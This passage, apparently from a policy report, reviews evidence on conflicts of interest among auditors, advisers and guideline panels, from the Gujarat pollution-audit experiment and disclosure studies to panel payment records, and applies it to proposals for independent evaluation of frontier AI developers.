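Towards the end, the engineers also checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At those plants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The soot and dust readings suggest that they did this by reporting values just under the limit. Auditors placed 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The engineers found 59% of plants over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

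Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors still understated their readings, since 39% of the auditors' dust readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules, and firms that did so reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the new rules did more than attract more honest firms. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports directly with the repeat readings, the difference between the two sets of rules was of similar size but less certain (P = 0.12), because they had far fewer readings.

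Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Several very dirty plants under the old rules contributed to this gap, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, and the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, because the regulator was much more likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them, and the same may well be true of honest reports about AI.

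Nobody knows which of the four parts caused the effect, because the researchers introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test each one separately. Two comparisons hint that the accuracy pay and the engineers' checks both helped. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy pay began, and auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after the engineers had checked one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

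The parts also probably depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, paying from a central pool would not stop them from choosing a lenient one. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it got. The researchers also point out that two years is short, and that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

The main problem with applying this evidence to AI is indirectness. A second team can measure the dust in smoke a few days after the first. A second team could repeat a test on a fixed version of a model in much the same way, but it could not measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is "very low".

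### What a lenient verdict is worth

A small model shows why choosing the judge gives a client so much influence. Suppose an evaluator has a chance *p* of being rehired after each job, and gets no more work from that client once it goes elsewhere. The expected number of further jobs is

$$p+p^2+p^3+\dots=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The following figures are illustrative. If a lenient evaluator's chance of rehire after each job is 0.9, it can expect 9 more jobs. If a strict evaluator's chance is 0.6, it can expect 1.5. The strict evaluator is still more likely than not to get the next job, but it can expect 7.5 fewer jobs in total. At a profit of $100,000 per job, an evaluator therefore has a $750,000 incentive to be lenient, even if the client never offers a bribe or makes a threat.

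Now suppose a third party assigns jobs at random, so that an evaluator's chance of getting the next one is *q* whatever its last verdict was. Strict and lenient evaluators can both expect *q*/(1 − *q*) further jobs, so leniency brings no extra work, even if *q* is low. An evaluator might get less work than before, but none of it would depend on pleasing the client.

Random assignment doesn't stop bribery, but repeat checks help. Suppose *q* is 0.9, a false report has a one-in-five chance of discovery, and discovery ends the evaluator's career, costing them nine future jobs. A false report then costs the evaluator 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 jobs on average, or $180,000 at $100,000 a job. A client would have to offer more than that, whereas a much smaller bribe might be enough without checks.

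The model also leaves out evaluators' career plans and investments. Evaluators who hope to work for the developer one day, or who own shares in it, have a reason to be lenient however they got the assignment.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Changing who pays is expensive, so institutions usually ask judges to disclose their ties and leave readers to adjust for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this approach with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and suggested its value. The others acted as estimators, who read a suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and then guessed its value.

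Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group their advisers did too. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, but only one of these groups told the estimators so. Cain's dissertation gives the averages:

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
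| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators moved further from the advice, but only by about $2.50, so they made larger errors.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

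The experiment has weaknesses. The differences in earnings between the two conflict groups were not quite significant at the usual 5% level. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes made their guesses more accurate. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, very close to the jars' true average of $18.16, so the larger errors seem to have come from more scattered guesses.

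The follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), used a more realistic task, in which people guessed the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh with help from a better-informed adviser. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. In a related study, many advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but a smaller group held back because they thought obvious exaggeration would backfire.

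Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the person picked the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. People told of the conflict by their adviser trusted the advice less but felt awkward about seeming to accuse the adviser. They complied less often if they learned of the conflict privately from someone else, or could choose in private. This is a reason to publish evaluators' ties in a register, so that a regulator doesn't first learn of them from the evaluator in person.

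### When disclosure reduces bias

Other experiments found that disclosure can reduce bias. It did so in Koch and Schmidt's experiments when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised got feedback, and in Church and Kuang's when people could punish bad advisers. Sah found that disclosure can reduce or increase bias, depending on whether advisers think their profession puts clients or itself first.

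Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the favorable experiments often made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt told advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside it was plainly dishonest, and feedback often exposed it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the system automatically punished bad advisers whenever the client asked for sanctions. In ordinary life, a conflicted adviser usually gives an opinion that could be honest, and often believes it. This is a good reply, although Cain had a clear intellectual conflict because he was defending his own earlier findings. The article declares no conflicts of interest.

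Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. There is also some evidence from real clinics. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) found that doctors who told patients that specialists tend to favor their own specialty's treatment recommended their own treatment more strongly.

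AI evaluators resemble the advisers in Cain's experiments in that outsiders can rarely prove their judgements wrong. But evaluators publish under their own names, and other specialists read their reports closely. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that an evaluator would become more biased after disclosing a tie, though they are better evidence that readers would not correct for the tie properly.

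In another study by Cain's team, disclosure did help when people also had advice from someone without a conflict. They gave the conflicted advice less weight, but only if they received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

### How doctors and reviewers read disclosed funding

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested how doctors respond to funding disclosures on drug trials. They showed 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The 27 versions covered every combination of drug, trial rigor (low, medium or high) and funding disclosure (a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health, or none).

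The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported that doctors were less willing to believe and act on a trial if industry had funded it, however rigorous it was. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study, defended the doctors' skepticism. Research on sponsorship bias gives the doctors some support.

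Two later trials found no such effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners one summary of a real industry-funded trial. Some summaries left out the funding, some named the funder, and some also listed the authors' ties to it. Doctors rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Naming the funder changed the average by +0.2 points (interval −0.6 to 1.0), and naming both the funder and the ties changed it by −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.4). The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, so doctors may still have discounted the results slightly.

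Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. They rated it 4.64 out of 10 with disclosed industry funding and 4.76 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet they strongly agreed that companies can influence results, giving that statement 8.0 out of 10. They did rate a trial that favored the new drug 0.81 points less credible than one that didn't.

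The results may conflict because the doctors knew different things about the studies. Kesselheim's participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, so they had reason to pay attention to the funding line. The French and Dutch doctors knew only that the study was about how they interpreted research, so the conditions were closer to those in which doctors normally read.

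Expert reviewers did no better. John et al. (2019), in *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly varied whether reviewers at a medical journal saw authors' disclosures. Seeing them did not change the reviewers' quality ratings, although the reviewers considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019), which describes the same trial of nearly 1,500 submitted papers, suggests that reviewers had no clear guidance on how a conflict should affect a score.

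That explanation also fits the psychiatrists, who believed that funding matters but didn't apply that belief to what they were reading. An AI evaluator's funding statement would probably have the same problem, because a reader who learns that a developer paid for a test can't tell whether to trust the result a little less or ignore it. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues for moving from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

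### Four proposals for AI

Four recent proposals would change who selects or pays the people who judge AI developers. None has had a test like the one in Gujarat, but each can be compared with it.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball have argued for versions of a system in which governments license private verifiers and developers pay them for oversight. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund that hires the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to licensed verifiers.

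| Scheme | Who picks the judge | Who pays | What keeps the judge accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Possible loss of certificate |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random draw | Central pool | Repeat checks, then accuracy pay |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | The developer | Government licence |
| Assessment fund | The fund | Pooled contributions | Eligibility rules, rotation, a second pair of eyes |
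| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Opt-in industry fees | Accreditation, government oversight |
| Compulsory insurance | Usually the developer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer pays for its mistakes |

The idea of licensed verifiers has made the most progress in US legislatures. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire them. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this session.

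None of these schemes, as AI Frontiers describes them, would normally stop developers from choosing and paying their verifiers. They closely resemble Gujarat's old rules, under which auditors filed false passes even though the state certified them, received their reports and could take away their certificates. A lenient verifier is also more valuable to a company if the certificate protects the company in court.

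Supporters answer that verifiers understand the technology better than any government agency does, and that competition will keep standards high. The first point is reasonable, but the second is harder to accept after Gujarat, where competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work. A market with only a few verifiers might do better, because each would have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can help, but note that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

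The assessment fund shares two features with the Gujarat experiment, since someone other than the developer would choose the assessor and pay them from a pool. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. They also propose rotating assessors after a set period. Rotation may help, but Gujarat's old rules already limited an auditor to three years at the same plant.

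The fund's weak point is that companies could influence the fund instead of influencing the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, but they would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If companies could stop contributing whenever they disliked the fund's choices, it would face the rehire problem too. A legal duty to pay would remove most of that pressure.

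The clearinghouse comes closest to Gujarat's new rules, because its central purpose is to assign auditors. The Federation of American Scientists argues that safety claims now rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This is true of most private assessments but slightly exaggerated overall, because a US government centre already tests some models before release. The federation's four main recommendations don't include repeating a sample of auditors' tests, though the government oversight it proposes could include this. The fees are voluntary, so a developer that expected a harsh audit might not take part.

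People who favor licensed verifiers also object that government rules can't keep pace with AI. This objection is weaker against a body that mainly assigns auditors than against one that writes detailed safety rules. A more practical objection is that auditors need time to learn a developer's systems, and reassigning them at random every year would waste that time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs to get to know a client. Random assignment also requires several evaluators who can do the job.

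Compulsory insurance comes closest to the Gujarat experiment's pay for accuracy. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to assess the risk carefully. It may still be lenient to keep developers from switching to a cheaper insurer, but the fear of claims should limit this.

How well that works depends on how soon mistakes show up. In Gujarat, an auditor's error could come to light within weeks. If an AI catastrophe had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year (an invented figure), an insurer would have a 99% chance of going ten years without such a claim. It could charge a tenth of the right premium throughout that time without a claim exposing the error. If the catastrophe did happen, the losses might exceed the insurer's assets, in which case it would have been carrying only part of the risk.

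Koivula and Tlaie admire the German inspection associations, which began when local businesspeople founded a group to inspect and insure boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. But they note that boilers fail one at a time, whereas harm from AI could be global and hit many insured companies at once. They also think insurance can reward careful assessment only if the law makes clear who is liable for the harm. Insurance should therefore work better for frequent, moderate harms, such as faulty code or leaked data, than for the rare disasters that dominate the debate over frontier models.

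## Surveys of who sits on guideline panels and AI standards committees

A common fund or a clearinghouse could stop developers from choosing their own assessors, but an assessor might still have older ties to the developer. Guideline panels have long had the same problem. Researchers have counted panel members' ties to industry for more than 20 years, at first from the members' own declarations and later from records of company payments.

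### What panel members declare

In *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011) reviewed 12 studies. Most of those that counted ties of any kind found them in 56% to 87% of guideline authors. In one survey, 7% of authors thought their own ties had influenced their conclusions, while 19% thought ties had influenced their colleagues' recommendations. Both figures could be accurate, since an author has many colleagues, but people also seem to notice bias more easily in others. None of the 12 studies covered intellectual conflicts.

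A larger review by Tabatabavakili, Khan and colleagues (2021), *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, covered 37 studies and 14,764 authors, 45% of whom had a financial tie. The figure ranged from 6% to 100% across studies, so the share on any particular panel could be far from the average.

Panels on the same disease can differ just as much. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control*, compared 13 guidelines on drugs that lower blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. On average, 44% of a guideline's authors declared a financial tie, and 30% had a tie to the maker of a patented drug that the guideline recommended. More than 90% of authors had ties in the guidelines from two American societies, while no authors did in three guidelines from England, Saudi Arabia and Wisconsin. The guidelines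 covered much the same subject, so the difference probably came from whom the organisations chose and what they asked them to declare.

People's declarations also vary between guidelines. In *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Shnier, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) found 48 authors who had worked on more than one of 28 Canadian guidelines, 20 of whom gave different declarations in different guidelines. Some may have started working for a new company in between, and journals don't all ask the same questions. Only one of the 45 Danish guidelines in *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) included a conflict of interest statement, although 53% of the authors had conflicts.

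### What payment records add

In the United States, researchers can check declarations against Open Payments, a government database of payments to doctors from drug and device companies. It records anything worth more than $10. *Financial conflicts of interest among US physician authors* (Mooghali, Glick and colleagues, 2023) used it to check 270 authors of 20 guidelines published in 2020.

Of those authors, 37% had declared a tie to industry, but 74% had received payments in the previous three years. Of the 169 who declared nothing, 101 had payments on record. Seven of the 22 panel chairs declared a tie, although 18 had one. Authors with payments were in the minority on only five of the 20 panels.

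These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a single lunch counts as a payment. Among authors who received payments, the median was $27,451 over three years, but a quarter received $1,385 or less. About 80% of the money was research funding paid through an institution. An author may also have followed a society's rules, which can cover less than three years.

Most of the money also goes to a few people. In *Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology*, 169 of 578 authors had received payments, and 38 of them received 88% of the total. Excluding those 38 would have left the cardiology societies with 93% of their authors. Nondisclosure was common here too. Of the 102 authors who received payments within two years of publication, 46 hadn't disclosed them.

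The gap also exists in Japan. According to *Pharmaceutical company payments to authors of the Japanese guidelines*, 171 of the 198 authors of a guideline on high blood pressure had received drug company money. Of these, 74 had received enough to have to declare it under the guideline's own criteria, and 27 of them failed to do so.

*Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* (Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) found that the declarations in the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline were mostly accurate, though one author failed to declare a research payment of more than $10,000. But the association asked about only one year, during which roughly a third of the 25 authors had financial ties. Over three years, a majority of 13 did. The panel would therefore pass a rule against conflicted majorities if the form covered one year, but fail it if the form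 covered three.

Checks like these need a good database, and few countries have one. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* notes that industry associations run most databases and that many let doctors opt out. In the United Kingdom, companies report only an estimated 55% of payments under individual names. In September 2026, after a scandal at the European Society of Cardiology, Spanish experts called for a central register (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Los conflictos de interés, bajo la lupa*).

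### The organisations behind the panels

A panel whose members have no financial ties to industry may still work for an organisation that has them. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, examined 95 medical organisations that had published 290 guidelines in 2012. Sixty of the organisations (63%) took money from drug or device companies. Only four of the 290 guidelines disclosed anything about the organisation's finances, so readers would usually not have learned about this funding even if they had studied every member's declaration.

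Campsall and colleagues also asked the organisations about their rules, and 60 answered in detail. Forty-one said most panel members had to be free of conflicts, yet 25 of those 41 had published a guideline in 2012 on which most members declared ties. The survey went out in late 2013 and early 2014, so some organisations may have adopted the rule after publishing the guideline, though it is unlikely that all 25 did. Only 15 of the 60 had a procedure for dealing with breaches.

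Policies still include few enforcement measures. Khabsa, Itani and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline organizations' guidance documents paper 5*, found 110 guideline organisations with a published policy on conflicts or funding. Only about 10% of conflict policies described a way to verify declarations. In the United States, a staff member could check a doctor's declaration in a few minutes using Open Payments.

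### Whether ties go with favorable recommendations

None of this shows that ties change what panels recommend. In 2011 Norris's team found only case studies on that question. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled comparisons between documents whose authors had financial conflicts and those whose authors did not. The documents included advisory committee reports, such as those advising the FDA on whether to approve a drug, and narrative reviews, which summarise research without a systematic search.

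| Type of document | Risk ratio for a favorable recommendation | 95% interval | Documents pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 86 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 629 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 284 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 457 |
| All four together | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 1,456 |

The guideline figure is uncertain for several reasons, most obviously the small number of guidelines. The interval runs from 7% fewer favorable recommendations to 69% more, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

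Confounding is harder to fix. Ideally, researchers would compare two guidelines on the same drug for the same patients, one written by authors with conflicts of interest and one by authors without them. Most of the studies instead compared guidelines on different topics, such as different cancer drugs. If companies spend most on the experts who work with their best new drugs, conflicted panels will recommend more drugs simply because they have better ones to consider. Nejstgaard and colleagues applied GRADE to their own findings and rated the certainty low or very low, depending on the version they used.

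Undeclared ties probably pull the estimate the other way. Eleven of the 21 studies relied entirely on what authors had disclosed, so some "unconflicted" guidelines had conflicted authors. If the true ratio is *R* and a share *m* of the supposedly unconflicted guidelines are mislabelled, the ratio that researchers observe is

$$R_{\text{obs}}=\frac{R}{1-m+mR}$$

In the payment records from 2020, about 60% of authors who declared nothing had a tie. If the same share of guidelines were mislabelled, a true ratio of 1.26 would appear as only 1.09. This is a rough illustration, since an author isn't a guideline, but it shows how inaccurate declarations can hide an effect.

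The interval around the combined estimate of 1.26 excludes 1, but the researchers decided to combine the four types only after the planned analyses, and an editorial is a poor guide to what a panel does. Votes on advisory committees are better evidence because voting is close to what panel members do. Across 17,816 individual votes, members with a financial conflict voted in favor of a product 1.14 times as often as members without one (interval 1.07 to 1.21), which is a small but fairly precise effect.

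By contrast, the 2013 diabetes study found no significant link between authors' ties and the drugs their guidelines recommended. The test was weak because it covered only 13 guidelines and counted a drug as recommended if the guideline listed it as suitable for any group of patients, however small. It therefore treated a drug recommended as everyone's first choice the same as one kept as a last resort, although the difference would matter greatly to the manufacturer.

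The direction of causation is also unclear. A company looking for a speaker will tend to approach someone who already likes its drug. In that case the fee doesn't change the speaker's opinion, but an organisation that fills its panel with paid speakers still gets an unusually enthusiastic panel. The organisation would therefore have a reason to limit their number even if all of them were honest.

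Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a plain-language account of the same review, advises doctors and patients to rely mainly on guidelines by authors without financial conflicts. This is a sensible precaution, but *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* describes the evidence better in its more cautious view that the influence of such conflicts on recommendations remains uncertain.

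### Rules about who should sit on a panel

Under the Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards, a guideline panel should combine clinicians with methodologists, who specialize in judging evidence, and should include people whom the guideline will affect. At a minimum, a current or former patient and a patient advocate should help frame the questions and review the draft. Candidates should declare their interests before they are appointed. Where possible, no member should have a conflict; otherwise, members with conflicts should be a minority. The chair should have no conflicts, and the guideline's funders should have no role in writing it.

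The Guidelines International Network's minimum criteria, as listed by MAGICapp, also call for a mix of health professionals, methodologists, topic experts and patients. They set no cap on members with conflicts of interest and have no rule about the chair. Under the stricter principles the network published in 2015, the chair should have no conflicts, and nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.

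On the blood-clot panel, a specialist would know which patients tend to bleed, a methodologist might notice that two papers reported the same trial, and a patient could describe what years of blood tests are like. A mix of professions also dilutes interests that don't come from company payments. In the one study of such interests that Nejstgaard and colleagues found, breast screening guidelines with a radiologist among the authors recommended routine screening 2.10 times as often as those without. The study covered only 12 guidelines, and the confidence interval was wide (0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists also earn part of their living from screening, so their interest is partly financial.

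A cap on conflicted members gives less protection than it seems to. Take a panel of 13, the median in Campsall's survey, with six conflicted members, and suppose that each of the others has an independent 30% chance of favoring a drug. If the six always vote for it as a block, the drug needs just one more vote, and the chance of getting it is

$$1-0.7^7\approx 92\%$$

With 13 unconflicted members, the chance of a majority would be about 6%. Real panels are far from the worst case. If a conflict only makes each conflicted member 1.14 times as likely to vote yes, as in the advisory committee data, the chance rises to about 8%. Capping conflicted members at just under half of the panel therefore works well when each is slightly biased, but not when they vote as a group.

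No good evidence supports setting the cap at half. Nejstgaard's team found no difference between documents with a conflicted majority and those with a conflicted minority, though they had little data to detect one. None of their studies could test whether a conflicted chair matters more than other members. The argument for an unconflicted chair is that chairs set the agenda, decide who speaks and often draft the text.

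### Experts who advise but do not vote

Some organisations let experts with conflicts of interest contribute knowledge but not decide recommendations. The American College of Chest Physicians took this approach for its 2012 guideline on preventing and treating blood clots. A methodologist without important conflicts led each chapter. Specialists with conflicts could help collect and interpret the evidence, but only members without important conflicts were supposed to decide the recommendation on a given question. The college treated intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones, so a researcher who had run the main trial of a drug faced the same limits as a paid consultant.

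The American College of Physicians grades conflicts instead, and publishes what it does about each one. ACP's *Conflicts of Interest Management* (2026) shows how this worked for a committee meeting on 28 and 29 April. One member had helped to run a study funded by Grail, a company that sells a blood test for cancer. While that role lasted, the college rated the conflict as high and recused the member from discussion, authorship and voting on three topics. The role ended on 15 April. From the next day the college rated the conflict as low, so the member could take full part in every topic at the meeting. Few organisations publish this much detail, which lets outsiders see that the college required no waiting period for this tie.

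An expert who is recused only from the vote can still have a good deal of influence by persuading the people who do vote. About 43% of the policies that Khabsa's team reviewed exclude people with conflicts of interest from discussions, and the same share exclude them from voting.

The evidence on whether such rules work is indirect. In Campsall's survey, each additional procedure in an organisation's conflict policy was associated with 9% fewer recommendations for patented products and 32% more against them. Organisations reported between 5 and 17 procedures. If the first figure held across that range, an organisation with 17 procedures would make only about a third as many recommendations for patented products as one with 5 (0.91¹² ≈ 0.32). The procedures alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. Organisations with more procedures probably differ in other ways, such as relying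 less on industry money.

The FDA tightened its limits on advisory committee members' conflicts of interest in 2008, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The one study in Nejstgaard's analysis that used only meetings from 2008 onwards found a weaker link between conflicts and favorable votes than the three other studies. The new rules may explain this, but so could a different mix of drugs.

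### Whether strict exclusion loses too much expertise

The usual objection to excluding experts with conflicts of interest is that nobody competent would be left. If three-quarters of the doctors who now write American guidelines have received payments, excluding them would leave only a quarter of the current writers to do the work.

But the three-quarters include people who accepted only a small benefit, such as a free meal. A rule that excluded only people with large payments would remove far fewer, as the cardiology figures show. Specialists can also advise a panel without voting, and the panel can check what they say against the systematic review. Some panels already manage without financial ties. None of the 27 people on the 2010 diabetes drug guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had a declared financial conflict.

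Existing panels aren't always as expert as people who raise this objection assume, either. Malhotra and Bajaj (2023) looked at the panels that advise American doctors on when to order scans. On 15 panels (44%), more than half the members had published no relevant papers. Publications are only one measure of expertise, since a radiologist can learn a great deal from 20 years of reading scans. Still, an organisation that accepts members without a research record can't easily argue that only leading researchers are qualified to serve.

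The objection is stronger for rare diseases, where a handful of specialists may have run every trial, and for frontier AI, where much of the knowledge of how to train and test the largest models is inside a few companies. People who leave those companies may keep shares in them.

### The same questions for AI committees

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act, has a very different membership from a guideline panel. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. That would exceed the Institute of Medicine's cap on panel members with conflicts of interest, which also counts ties much weaker than a full-time job.

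The comparison is a little unfair, because standards committees bring interested parties together on purpose. Everyone on a committee knows which members work for companies such as Microsoft, so those ties aren't hidden. National standards bodies hold the formal votes, not individual members or their employers. The argument for this system is that engineers who build AI systems know which requirements are testable, and that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Corporate Europe Observatory also has its own position to defend, and a consultant doesn't necessarily speak for a technology company.

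Most of the work on a standard happens in drafting, long before a vote. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which few consumer groups can afford. Once the EU has formally adopted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. A vague requirement for testing would therefore help every developer that has to meet it.

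The EU's scientific panel of independent experts is closer to a guideline panel and has stricter rules. It advises the Commission on general-purpose models and can alert it to models that pose a serious risk. The Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. Article 68 of the AI Act requires them to have current expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. Each expert's declaration of interests is public, and the Commission's AI Office must manage any conflicts.

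As written, this is stricter than the Institute of Medicine's standard, which tolerates a conflicted minority. But Article 68 doesn't specify how long an expert must have been independent. The period matters because only a minority of the diabetes panel had conflicts when they were counted over one year, but a majority did over three, and AI researchers change jobs more often than most doctors do. The article also doesn't settle whether a professor is independent if a developer gives the professor's laboratory free computing power.

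The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. The resolution that created the panel in August 2025 allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation and bars UN employees. It requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts but does not bar employees of AI developers. The affiliation limit stops one company from dominating the panel, but several companies with the same interest could still do so.

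That matters less than it would for the EU panel, because the UN panel's job is to summarise research without prescribing policy. It is more like a team that writes reviews than a panel that makes recommendations. But conflicts of interest can bias summaries too, since medical reviews by authors with financial conflicts reached favorable conclusions about twice as often as other reviews.

Outsiders would struggle to check these declarations. AI has no public equivalent of Open Payments, so nobody can look up what a developer has given a panel member in consulting fees, research grants or computing credits.

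## Who pays outside AI evaluators and what their conflict rules cover

There is no public record of payments for AI evaluations, so anyone tracing the money has to rely on what developers and evaluators publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces it for 75 system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. The researchers listed every evaluation the cards cite, identified who ran it, and matched each evaluator to its funders. They mapped 519 evaluations, about seven per card. Developers ran 68% of these, which leaves roughly 166 run by outsiders, about two per card.

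The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, as expected in a field where Brundage and colleagues found only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government ones. Some outside evaluators also receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

The funding behind them comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and it is more concentrated than chance would produce. The comparison with chance matters because even random funding would be a little uneven. One common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the funders' shares:

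$$C=\sum_i s_i^2$$

In an invented example, one funder makes 20 of 40 grants and ten others make two each, so *C* is 0.275. If every grant came from a funder picked at random, some funders would still make more grants than others, and *C* would average about 0.11. Chance doesn't explain the difference between these two values.

Because funding is concentrated, two evaluators who agree may share a funder, so a regulator who wants a second opinion should check who pays for it. Concentrated funding isn't evidence of biased verdicts.

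The study is preliminary and can include only what someone has disclosed. It misses any outside test that a developer commissioned but left out of the system card, and any donor an evaluator hasn't named. Funding is less concentrated than it looks if the missing donors are small and numerous, but more concentrated if they are the same large foundations again, and it is hard to guess which. A count of evaluations also gives a quick run of a public test the same weight as an investigation that took months.

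Developers decide which outside results go into a system card, and they may not choose the most reassuring ones. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have promoted "somewhat scary capability results" to their own advantage, since a frightening model also seems impressive. Outside work on less flattering subjects may never appear in the cards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

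### Donations, fees and employees' money

The evaluators' own pages are more informative than the system cards. Three of the four organisations that OpenAI named as embedded assessors in November have published funding rules, and each of the three funds itself differently.

METR depends on donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew and Packard, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

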